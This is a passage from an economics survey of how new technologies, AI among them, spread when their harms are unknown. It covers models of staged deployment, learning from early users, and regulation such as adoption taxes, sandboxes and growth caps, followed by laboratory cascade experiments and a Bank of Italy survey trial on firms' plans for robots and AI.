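The quiet period is also less useful for finding faults than its length suggests. With three early users, a fault that affects one firm in a hundred has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing. It is much more likely to appear during the wave, when a large share of firms is already exposed. Staged access could help if the developer used the quiet period to recruit more early users than would have adopted on their own.

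### Choices and outcomes

Firms in these models see what others choose but never how those choices turn out. A purchase shows only what the buyer believed beforehand, and not even that if the buyer was copying someone else. A hundred adoptions can therefore look like overwhelming support while reflecting the evidence of only two buyers. Gradual deployment depends on news of what happened after the purchase.

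Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which such news arrived late. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had eaten the corn and decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this may have been a wrong cascade that corrected itself. The growers could reverse their choice simply by planting the old seed the next season.

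When outcomes are visible, people have a stronger reason to let others go first. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) begins with Werner Forssmann, a German physician who in 1929 secretly pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his heart. Animal tests had gone well, but doctors widely believed the procedure would kill a person, and someone had to try it. In Wagner's model, the first investor's result reveals to everyone whether the investment pays. If one firm's decision to hold back would discourage all the others, some firm may invest immediately. Otherwise firms wait, each hoping another will take the risk.

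Zhang's and Wagner's models also differ on who moves first. In Zhang's, it is the firm with the best evidence. In Wagner's, when some firms know much more than others, the badly informed ones tend to move sooner and drive out the well informed. These early adopters still produce evidence for everyone else, but they may be the least able to recognise a fault or limit the damage.

People can settle on the worse option even when they see how earlier choices turned out. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model with two options, one worth either 1 or −1 and the other either 2 or −2. If early evidence favours the first option and it turns out to be worth 1, everyone may stay with it and never find out whether the other is worth 2. People learn only about options that someone has tried, and nobody has a private reason to experiment for others' benefit.

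### Bad news from early users

Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model what gradual deployment relies on, problems surfacing among early users while others watch. A new product, such as a surgical procedure, is either good and worth 1 to each person who adopts it, or bad and worth −1. Adoption is irreversible. A bad product can suffer a breakdown, a public failure that proves it is bad and ends all further adoption. A good product never does. Breakdowns of a bad product arrive at the rate

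ε + λn

where n is the flow of new adopters, λ measures how readily each one's bad experience becomes public, and ε stands for outside sources such as watchdog agencies. The faster people adopt, the sooner a fault comes to light.

While nothing goes wrong, people become more optimistic. Let b₀ be the probability they give at the start to the product being good, and let A be the number who have adopted by time t. If no breakdown has occurred, the probability is now

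b = b₀ / (b₀ + (1 − b₀) × e^(−(εt + λA)))

Silence is more reassuring after many adoptions than after few, because a bad product has had more chances to fail.

Two cutoff times divide adoption into three phases. Before the first cutoff, nobody adopts and information comes only from outside sources. Between the cutoffs, some people who could adopt do so while others wait to learn from them. After the second cutoff, everyone adopts at the first opportunity, because too few people remain to produce much more news. Either of the first two phases can be missing. The middle one appears only if people are patient, not too optimistic at the start, and numerous or well informed enough to learn much from each other.

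Everyone in the model is identical, so in the middle phase adopting and waiting must be equally good. Waiting a moment longer saves a loss of 1 if a breakdown occurs in that moment, which is worth (1 − b)(ε + λn). It also postpones an expected gain of 2b − 1, which costs r(2b − 1) when r is the interest rate. Setting the two equal gives the flow of adopters:

n = r(2b − 1) / (λ(1 − b)) − ε/λ

The phase begins when b reaches (ε + r)/(ε + 2r), unless so few people are left by then that everyone adopts straight away. As people grow more confident, they lose more by waiting, so they keep waiting only if news arrives faster, which requires more adopters. Adoption therefore accelerates, producing the familiar S-curve even though consumers are identical and don't imitate each other.

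In a numerical example, the interest rate is 10 per cent, the initial belief is 60 per cent, there are no outside sources, and people can adopt whenever they like. Adoption begins immediately. (If watchdogs exposed a bad product at a rate of 0.1 a year, nobody would adopt for the first 2.9 years.) If everyone adopted a bad product, it would cause two public breakdowns on average under weak reporting and four under strong reporting. The table shows what happens as long as no breakdown occurs.

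| Year | Belief that the product is good | Chance that a bad product would have been exposed by now | Share adopted, weak reporting | Share adopted, strong reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 79% | 61% | 47% | 24% |
| 10 | 91% | 86% | 98% | 49% |

When reporting is weak, 2.5 per cent of people adopt each year at first. Adoption then speeds up, and everyone has adopted after ten years rather than the 40 it would take at the initial pace.

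Strong reporting halves the share of people who have adopted at each date in the table, and people learn no faster. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. Once some people are waiting for others' experience, better reporting makes waiting more attractive, and the longer wait cancels the benefit. Average welfare is 0.2 in both cases because people are indifferent between waiting and adopting on the first day, which gives them 0.2 regardless of the reporting. If they could coordinate who goes first, better reporting would raise their welfare, which could approach 0.6 if the reporting were strong enough.

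When people get only occasional chances to adopt, better reporting even slows learning for a while before speeding it up, and an unusually impatient person ends up worse off. The effect disappears if there is so little reporting that nobody waits for it, and improving it then does help.

It also disappears when only good products make news. Everyone then adopts at the first opportunity until the lack of success stories makes them too pessimistic, and adoption stops unless a success revives it. Frick and Ishii mention film sites that list the best new releases but not the worst. Customers who hear about AI mainly through vendors' success stories are in a similar position and have little reason to adopt gradually.

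"Welfare" here covers only the adopters, whose loss from the slower spread of good products equals their gain from the slower spread of bad ones. Strong reporting looks better if a faulty product also harms bystanders. In the example, a bad product reaches 43 per cent of its potential users on average under weak reporting before a breakdown stops it or everyone has adopted, compared with 25 per cent under strong reporting, which is a large improvement for a regulator worried about patients or borrowers.

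Other assumptions in the model also favour gradual deployment. The model assumes that people know what share of the bad news reaches them. If firms secretly hid half of all breakdowns, people in the example would be 79 per cent confident by year eight, when the evidence justified only 71. The model also assumes that breakdowns become public immediately and everyone responds at once, so finding a fault requires a certain number of adopters but no extra time. Under strong reporting, half of all adoption takes place in the last ten months. If faults took a year to surface, people would plan for the delay, but those in a similar final rush would adopt without news of each other's breakdowns.

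### When waiting costs customers

Frick and Ishii leave out the possibility that a firm loses business while it waits. Suppose, as a simple extension, that a firm without the technology loses a fixed amount m to its rivals each year until a fault comes to light. Waiting then costs r(2b − 1) + m. In the example with weak reporting, let m be 0.02, a tenth of what an adopter expects to gain at the start. This doubles the initial pace of adoption, and everyone has adopted after 6.6 years instead of ten.

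The average reach of a bad product is still 43 per cent, because breakdowns depend on how many firms have adopted it, not how quickly they did so. This type of rivalry is therefore harmless if faults show immediately, but if they take a year or two to surface, more firms adopt the product in the meantime.

The loss from waiting may also grow as more rivals adopt, and then possibly no firm will wait. Suppose that all other firms adopt on the first day. A firm that holds back briefly has a probability of 0.4 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 0.35, of seeing a breakdown and so avoiding a loss of 1. Its expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.35. Without rivalry, it does better to wait, so a general rush cannot be an equilibrium. But if the others' head start would reduce its payoff by more than 0.35, it adopts too. Every firm reasons the same way, so the rush becomes an equilibrium. This is competitive herding,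 and better reporting does little to prevent it. Doubling the number of reports raises the expected gain from waiting only from 0.35 to 0.39, and no amount of reporting can raise it above 0.4, the initial probability that the product is bad.

Rivalry can also make firms hold back, if only the first to succeed is paid. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies investors who try one after another to achieve an innovation that may be impossible, using a technology whose results appear only after a lag. When the lag is long, many earlier attempts are still undecided and any of them may win first, so at times investors stop altogether until some of those attempts have failed. If investors can also choose when to invest, and the lag is long enough, they invest in waves exactly one lag apart, so that those in each wave see the previous wave's results before committing.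 This model describes developers racing for a breakthrough better than customers choosing a product, since a customer and its rivals can all profit from the same system.

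## Models of how fast to adopt when harms are unknown

A firm deciding when to adopt a technology weighs its own gains and losses. It has little reason to count harm to bystanders, and it earns nothing from what others learn from its experience. Some economists therefore ask how fast a society that counted both would want a technology to spread when nobody yet knows whether it is harmful. Two well-known answers for AI reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they differ on whether people discover harm as time passes or only through use.

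### Learning with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, an event called a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every year without one makes people more confident that none will come. When it strikes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage of k times its output. Switching back to the old technology would stop the damage, but with probability η a sector can't switch back, and the damage continues forever.

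If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (k − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the bracket is the loss from being trapped. Sectors with low k should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows, so the best path is gradual and usually accelerates.

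In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of all sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table gives the adoption dates from their formula. In one case, firms decide when to adopt and bear only the square root of the damage, so a firm that causes damage of 5 bears 2.2.

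| Growth of the new technology | Who decides | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Society | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 2.6% a year | Firms | Year 18 | Year 27 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | Society | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |
| 3.8% a year | Firms | Year 9 | Year 33 | Year 40 |

A technology that improves faster starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when damage is large, faster growth eventually slows optimal adoption. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities and is permanent, so its present value rises as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The present value is 71 times the first year's damage at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 times at 3.8 per cent.

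That result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. If people could repair it after 20 years, the two multiples would be about 17 and 20, and faster growth would add little to the loss from being trapped. The result also depends on damage growing with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold each sector's damage fixed. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. They argue that many of the dangers people expect from AI do grow with capability. That seems right for cyberattacks but is less obvious for harms such as students no longer learning to write.

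This model's case for slow adoption differs from the one AI developers make. In the model, nobody learns anything from early adopters, because news of a disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Slow adoption helps only because fewer sectors are stuck with the technology when the news comes.

### Limits by sector

Firms in the model adopt too early because they don't bear all the damage they cause. This happens even though each sector has a single firm and so no competition within it. Competitive herding would make adoption even earlier. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. If the sectors that do the most harm to others bear the least of it themselves, they adopt first when they should adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for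 the platforms.

A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms in that sector ignore. A single rate delays all firms but cannot change the order in which they adopt, because the firms with the smallest private losses still adopt first.

When separate taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a rule they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors whose potential damage to society is below some threshold may adopt when they like, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. Without the rule, a restricted firm would adopt as soon as it expected to break even. Because the firm bears only part of the potential damage, adoption at that point would be an expected loss for society, so a short delay is a gain. A permanent ban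 would go too far, because confidence in the technology keeps growing while no disaster occurs.

The rule requires a regulator to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman think this requirement is reasonable and point to the European Union's AI Act, which treats uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on adoption. They call this a simplification and defend it on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post on an early version of the paper, objected that early adoption may help people learn, especially if it is selective. It added that slowing down looks worse when there are rival nations with "less aligned" values. Acemoglu and Lensman later listed learning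 from early adopters as a subject for future work.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harms become apparent only when people use the technology. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Altman similarly said in a 2025 interview that the only way to address AI risks is "to ship product and learn".

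Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share x of the market that adopts. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, which ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption. The second period counts δ times as much as the first.

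Take b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 25 per cent. Adoption is then worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 per period on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would still adopt. The value of learning comes from people who drop or avoid a harmful technology, each of whom saves d − b = 2. The total value of a plan is therefore

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × P × S

where P is the probability that someone discovers the harm if it exists, and S is the share of the market that can still act on the discovery. The first term is the value of having x adopt now and everyone adopt later, whatever happens. The formula holds as long as the planner goes on to full adoption when no harm appears.

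If adoption is reversible, everyone can act on bad news, so S is 1, and P is x. Both terms grow with x, so the planner should have the whole market adopt at once. This is worth 0.925, nearly twice the 0.475 that full adoption would be worth if nobody could learn from it.

Even a fairly pessimistic planner should do this. Full adoption is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive as long as

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

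In the example, the cut-off is 49 per cent. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 33 per cent. Between these two values, the planner expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether the technology is safe.

### When users cannot go back

If adoption is irreversible, those who have adopted are stuck, and only the remaining 1 − x can act on bad news. The value of learning is then proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest when half the market has adopted. With fewer adopters the harm probably stays hidden, and with more there are fewer people left to warn. Because adoption is also worth something in itself here, the best share is above one half:

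x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

In the example, this means having 78 per cent adopt first. That is worth 0.497, only slightly more than the 0.475 from having everyone adopt at once. If the chance of harm is below 21 per cent, the planner should let everyone adopt at once, even though adoption is irreversible.

A more pessimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at one in three, expects adoption to break even in the first period and should have half the market adopt as an experiment. The best share falls to 41 per cent as the chance of harm rises to 37 per cent, and above that it drops to zero.

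The formulas here follow from Gans's assumptions but differ from those in the 2024 draft, which contains algebra errors. For instance, the draft's formula would put the cut-off for reversible adoption at 90 per cent in this example, but full adoption at that level of risk loses about 1.6. Correcting these errors does not change the qualitative conclusion. Gans (2025), published under the same title, still finds that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

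If a rush makes everyone adopt in the first period, the cost depends on the chance of harm and on whether people can go back:

| Chance of harm | Can adopters go back? | Best share in the first period | Value of the best plan | Value if everyone rushes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | 100% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 25% | No | 78% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 40% | Yes | 100% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 40% | No | 0% | 0 | −0.38 |

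Competitive herding does no damage in the cases where adoption is reversible. It may even help, since firms otherwise tend to wait for others to try a technology first. When adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 40 per cent, herding causes a substantial loss by leading firms to adopt a technology that society should leave alone.

All of this assumes that the harm appears, and that everyone can respond to it, before the second period begins. A period therefore has to last at least as long as the detection lag plus the response lag. If developers expand access after a year but the harm takes three years to appear, a first year without observed harm is no evidence of safety, and the argument for learning by use no longer holds.

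Gans's practical advice is milder than his model implies. *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), his commentary reprinted in the Oman Observer, calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. The 2024 draft adds that people need an alternative to switch to. If nearly all development follows one design, a regulator who discovers a flaw in it may find no workable replacement, so Gans favours public funding for other designs even while one dominates the market.

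### Putting the two together

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption and Gans's can both hold for the same technology. Some harms are discovered through laboratory tests and the passage of time, which Gans calls lab learning, and others only through use. His two-period example can include both. Let ℓ be the chance that a harm is discovered without use. Then P is ℓ + (1 − ℓ)x, and if adoption is irreversible, the best first-period share is as follows.

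| Chance that a harm comes to light without use | Best share to adopt first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 78% or more | 0% |

For most values of ℓ the best plan is partial adoption, and the disagreement is mainly about how much testing can find before release, which will differ from one harm to another. A laboratory can check whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but it can't easily check what happens to schools once every pupil has the model.

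Gans's assumption that P equals x is also extreme, because it means that a trial with 5 per cent of the market finds only 5 per cent of harms, however careful the trial is. If such a trial found 90 per cent of harms, having 5 per cent of the market adopt first would be worth 0.62 in the irreversible case with a 25 per cent chance of harm. Gans's best plan is worth 0.50 in that case and exposes far more people.

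### Testing with a few users

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a developer can release a system to a limited group, see what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The probability that the test produces information rises steeply with the first users and then more slowly. If only a test on the whole market is certain to be informative, this probability is s^a, where s is the share of the market in the test and a is between 0 and 1. The lower a is, the more likely a small test is to be informative.

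When the expected harm exceeds the benefit, the best test has size

s = (aΛ)^(1/(1 − a))

capped at the whole market. Λ is the value of the information to all potential users divided by the expected cost of releasing the system to them now. If each user gains 1, a harmful system does damage of 3 per user, and the chance of harm is 40 per cent, releasing to one more person costs 0.2 on average. Suppose that an informative test settles the question. Knowing the answer is then worth 0.54 per person, because in the 60 per cent of cases where the system is safe, everyone can use it in the next period. So Λ is 2.7. If a is 0.02, the best test covers 5 per cent of the market and produces an answer 94 per cent of the time. If a is 0.1, it covers 23 per cent. If a is 0.5, small tests are so uninformative that the best test is a full release, as in Gans's model.

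Guerreiro and colleagues focus mainly on disagreement between developers and regulators. Suppose the law makes a developer pay for all the harm its system causes, and a is 0.02. A developer that shares the regulator's estimate of a 40 per cent chance of harm tests on 5 per cent of the market. One that estimates 35 per cent tests on 23 per cent, and one that estimates 30 per cent skips the test and releases to everyone. Full liability therefore doesn't make a developer cautious if it believes the risk is low enough. A regulator could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but then every developer would gain by claiming to be worried.

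The proposed solution is to limit the number of users in two stages. In the first stage, the regulator permits either full release or a test with a fixed maximum number of users. In the second, it reviews the results and either permits wider release or orders a withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because in the model every developer wants to release at least as widely as the regulator allows. The same policy works when developers cannot pay for very large damages, whereas liability fails in that case even if everyone agrees on the risks.

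This solution looks ideal partly because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the limit will be too strict. A short test also detects only harms that appear quickly, however many users it has.

They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such limited release. They write that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would do this voluntarily.

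They treat irreversible release as a special case in which testing has no value, so the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. In Gans's model, irreversibility leads to partial adoption because people who haven't adopted yet can still stay away. His description fits an AI model offered through an API, because the developer can still refuse new customers, while theirs fits an AI model whose weights are public.

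### Limits on the speed of growth

A regulator rarely knows how a developer will learn about harm, or how much the developer already knows. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns. The policy they found charges a fixed fee and sets a hard limit on how far development may go, with no further charge below that limit.

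The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a developer gains 1 per user and bears half of the damage of 3 if harm occurs. It will continue as long as it puts the chance of harm below 67 per cent, while society would want it to stop if the chance is above 33 per cent. If no accident happens, the developer's estimate may fall from 60 to 50 per cent, which is still well above society's threshold. A tax proportional to development does not reliably stop such a developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that in the worst case, a long period without disasters keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. They suggest that this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme.

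*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the argument to a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. The regulator now gets the best guarantee by capping how much the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns. The cap is set at the growth the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly, so a developer that reaches the cap does what the regulator would have done. If a developer that cares less about harm than the regulator stays below the cap, it must have learned something worrying, and society is better off for its restraint.

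They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That is useful in an industry where companies expect rules to change. But the model has only one developer. If several compete, a separate cap for each still allows total use to grow quickly, and a cap in one country may shift growth to another. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be or how to enforce them.

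### How many people are exposed

If problems emerge through use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, but more people are using the technology by then. A rough calculation with inputs assumed for illustration shows which effect is larger.

Suppose the share of the market using a technology grows at a continuous rate g and is still small. A problem comes to light after a total amount of use E, measured in adopter-years as a share of the market. If E is 0.01, it takes as much use as 1 per cent of the market would generate in a year. With exponential growth, total use so far equals the current share divided by g, so the share exposed when someone recognises the problem is

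gE

Adoption continues during the response lag R, and by the time anyone acts the share exposed is

gE × e^(gR)

With E = 0.01, this gives:

| Growth rate g | Growth per year | Share exposed at recognition | After a response lag of 3 months | After a response lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 2% | 3.3% | 15% |

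If adoption starts at one in ten thousand, someone recognises the problem after 7.9 years when the growth rate g is 0.5 and after 2.7 years when g is 2. With a one-year response lag, the faster growth still exposes 18 times as many adopters, even though someone recognises the problem about five years earlier.

Most of this increase comes from the response lag. Cutting the lag from a year to six months lowers the share exposed from 15 to 5 per cent when g is 2, but only from 0.8 to 0.6 per cent when g is 0.5. Quick responses therefore matter most in markets where firms are rushing to adopt. If firms hide half of their failures, so that it takes twice as much use to recognise the harm, the share exposed doubles.

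The result also depends on the type of harm. Total use before anyone acts is E × e^(gR), which equals E at any adoption speed if the response is immediate. Fast adoption then doesn't worsen a harm that stops when use stops, such as bad advice that does no lasting damage, and it brings the benefits sooner. Gans's argument is strongest in this case. If adopters can't go back, the harm also depends on how many adopters there are, and that number rises with g even when the response is immediate.

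Faster adoption does more damage when harm emerges over time regardless of use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Suppose a problem appears two years after launch and the response takes another year. If adoption starts at one in ten thousand, 0.04 per cent of the market is exposed by then when g is 0.5, and 4 per cent when g is 2. Exposure rises 90-fold rather than 18-fold because faster adoption no longer brings the discovery forward.

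The Bass model provides a check on the result, because exponential growth cannot continue once a technology is common. With the values for consumer durables used earlier (p = 0.03 and q = 0.38), 33 per cent of eventual adopters are using the technology after five years. Doubling the imitation parameter q raises this to 66 per cent. If a rare fault instead takes half a market-year of use to appear, doubling q brings its discovery forward from 4.5 years after launch to 3.6. But if the response takes another year, 59 per cent of eventual adopters are exposed by then, compared with 38 per cent at the original q.

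Adoption figures can overstate this exposure because they include firms that are only experimenting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how a single company should time its use of AI, separates pilots from commitments that the company can't easily reverse. A company with many pilots may therefore be less exposed to a fault than one with a single system at the centre of its work. According to the paper, committing early makes sense when the immediate gains are large and the system can absorb later improvements, and a pilot makes sense when what the company learns will outlast the current AI model. It gives no general rule for moving faster or slower.

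## Experiments: laboratory games and trials with real firms

Models can show that rivalry might make firms adopt together, but not how strongly real people and firms respond to one another. Adoption records can't settle this either, because firms may also adopt together in response to a common shock. In an experiment, researchers control what participants know about each other's choices, so they can rule out such shocks. Economists have run such experiments with students playing for a few dollars and, more recently, with thousands of firms planning their use of AI and robots.

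### Following others in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people fall into cascades. One of two urns was chosen at random. Urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held one a and two b's. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and guess the urn. Each knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws, and a correct guess paid $2. If the first two students guess A, the third should guess A even after drawing a b, because the first two probably both drew a's, which leaves a two-in-three chance that the urn is A. In the basic version of the game, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible.

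People sometimes set aside their own evidence, but apparently less often than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type. A player who wants to be right should abandon private evidence as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. On average, players did so only when the odds against their evidence exceeded two to one. When following others was the better choice, players earned 53 per cent of what they could have earned, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

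Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker worked out which choice was better. Weizsäcker estimated from the recorded games how often each choice paid off. But over a limited number of rounds, private draws may by chance be right more or less often than the announced odds imply, so a player who sensibly relied on those odds can seem to have made a mistake. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues showed this by simulating players who knew the true odds and usually responded well to them. Judged by the true odds, these players followed others in 88 per cent of the cases in which it paid, but Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61 per cent.

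They then applied the true odds to 30,683 decisions by 2,948 real players. These players followed others in 60 per cent of the cases where doing so was the better choice, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own evidence had a 61 per cent chance of being wrong (odds of about 1.6 to one), they were as likely to abandon it as to follow it. They earned 87 per cent of the maximum when they should have followed others and 93 per cent when they should have trusted themselves.

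Both analyses therefore find that people follow others too little, though they disagree about how much people lose by it. If firms behave the same way, a firm whose own trial went badly will often hold back even when others have adopted, and the next firm can learn something from its refusal. Cascades then start later and rest on more evidence than the theory predicts. The same stubbornness could be harmful if a firm's own trial went well and it ignores a warning from somebody else. These experiments don't test that case, because players see what others guessed but not whether they were right.

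### When players choose their moment

Brunnermeier and Morgan (2006), in *Clock Games*, let players choose when to move, whereas in the urn game the experimenter decides who goes first. Six traders each hold one unit of an asset whose price rises by 2 per cent every half second. At a random moment its true value stops growing, but the price keeps rising. Each trader learns this at a random time within the next 45 seconds, without knowing whether the others have learned it yet. The first three to sell get the current price and the other three get only the true value, so a trader who waits can sell at a higher price but risks three others selling first.

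The players were 192 undergraduates at Berkeley, who earned about $15 each over 45 rounds. In some sessions, the computer notified players whenever someone in their group sold. The table shows average results for the last 25 rounds, after players had learned the game.

| | Sales hidden | Sales visible |
|---|---|---|
| From message to first sale | 3.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| From first to second sale | 11.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
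| From second to third sale | 7.7 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

When sellers could see each other's sales, the first seller waited about as long after receiving the message, but the gap between the first and second sales was about 80 per cent shorter. In a market for a new technology, a second adopter could use this gap to learn from the first.

In more than one round in ten, three traders also sold before the true value had stopped growing, when they would have earned more by keeping the asset. The theory predicts that this never happens. Some of these sales may have been accidental, since traders sold by moving the mouse over a box, although Brunnermeier and Morgan had already removed the most obvious mistakes from the data.

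The payoffs in this game almost force traders to rush. Once one trader sells, the other five compete for two remaining places, and whoever misses them takes a sudden loss. Firms would have less reason to hurry in a market where late adopters lose only a little. Traders can also infer from a sale that the seller probably received the message, whereas a firm's adoption of AI may reveal much less about what it knows.

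In other timing experiments, people waited rather than rushed. In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2003) let players delay their decision, at a cost, to watch what others did. Cascades were common, and some settled on the wrong choice. Players who had followed the majority to a wrong choice often waited longer in later rounds, which Sgroi attributed to cognitive bias. In *Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing*, participants chose when, if ever, to replace an existing technology with either a safe new one or a risky new one. Each round, they received noisy news about the risky one. Those deciding alone tended to wait too long.

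Because the experimenter sets the incentives, games with students playing for small stakes can test whether people respond to those incentives as a model assumes, but not whether firms face them. Unlike the students, a manager choosing an AI system has months rather than seconds to decide, can consult colleagues and may lose their job over a bad decision.

### Italian firms, robots and AI

The Bank of Italy has surveyed firms since 1972. For the 2025 round, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (*The Innovation Race*, 2025) added questions about robots, predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data) and generative AI (which produces content such as text and images). About 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees answered. They averaged 96 employees, though more than half had fewer than 50.

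Each firm first reported its own use of these technologies and guessed what share of firms in its sector and size class used any of them. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the actual share, which came from the previous year's survey and included firms that had planned to adopt by the end of 2024. This share ranged from 13 per cent among larger hotels and restaurants to 61 per cent in one group of larger manufacturers. Every firm then forecast how many of its rivals would use the technologies by 2027 and stated its own plans.

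Firms that received no information underestimated the share of their rivals that had adopted the technology by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93 per cent of them guessed at least 2.5 points too low. Learning the actual share raised firms' average forecast of adoption among rivals in 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent. Even the higher forecast was below the share they were told had already adopted, which averaged roughly 38 per cent. Cullen and colleagues estimate that firms gave about a quarter of the weight to the new figure and the rest to their own earlier guess.

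The information also changed plans for robots. Among informed firms, 44.3 per cent intended to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6 per cent of uninformed firms, a difference of 6.7 points. The increase was 11.2 points among firms that had underestimated their rivals most and 3.4 points among the rest, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups really differed. Intended use of predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and intended use of generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change is statistically significant. The data are also compatible with increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points respectively, so the trial does not show that firms ignore their rivals' use of AI.

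To measure how strongly firms respond to their rivals, Cullen and colleagues compared the information's effect on each firm's forecast of rivals' adoption with its effect on the firm's own plans. For example, if the information raises a firm's forecast by eight percentage points and its own probability of adopting by six, the slope is 6/8, or 0.75. They used two-stage least squares, which averages such comparisons over all firms and uses only the differences in forecasts created by distributing the information at random. For robots, the slope is 0.704, which is evidence of strategic complementarity. A firm that expects one more percentage point of its rivals to adopt is 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots itself.

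Because the researchers tested three technologies, chance alone would produce at least one average effect as strong as the one for robots about 8 per cent of the time. The slope is more convincing, at 3.5 standard errors from zero. For *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), the researchers registered the trial publicly only after analysing the first survey, so the registration did not commit them to any particular test of these plans.

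Most respondents could also go back and change their first guess after seeing the actual share, and some did. The researchers therefore predicted each firm's first guess from its characteristics, using data from the uninformed firms. These predictions explain less than a third of the variation between firms and make the estimated slope less precise. The average increase of 6.7 points does not depend on them.

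### Twelve countries, one technology

*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports a similar trial from late 2025 that involved three of the same researchers. It used a survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission on how firms finance themselves. The 3,316 firms came from twelve euro-area countries, and more than half had fewer than 15 employees. The trial's questions concerned only AI.

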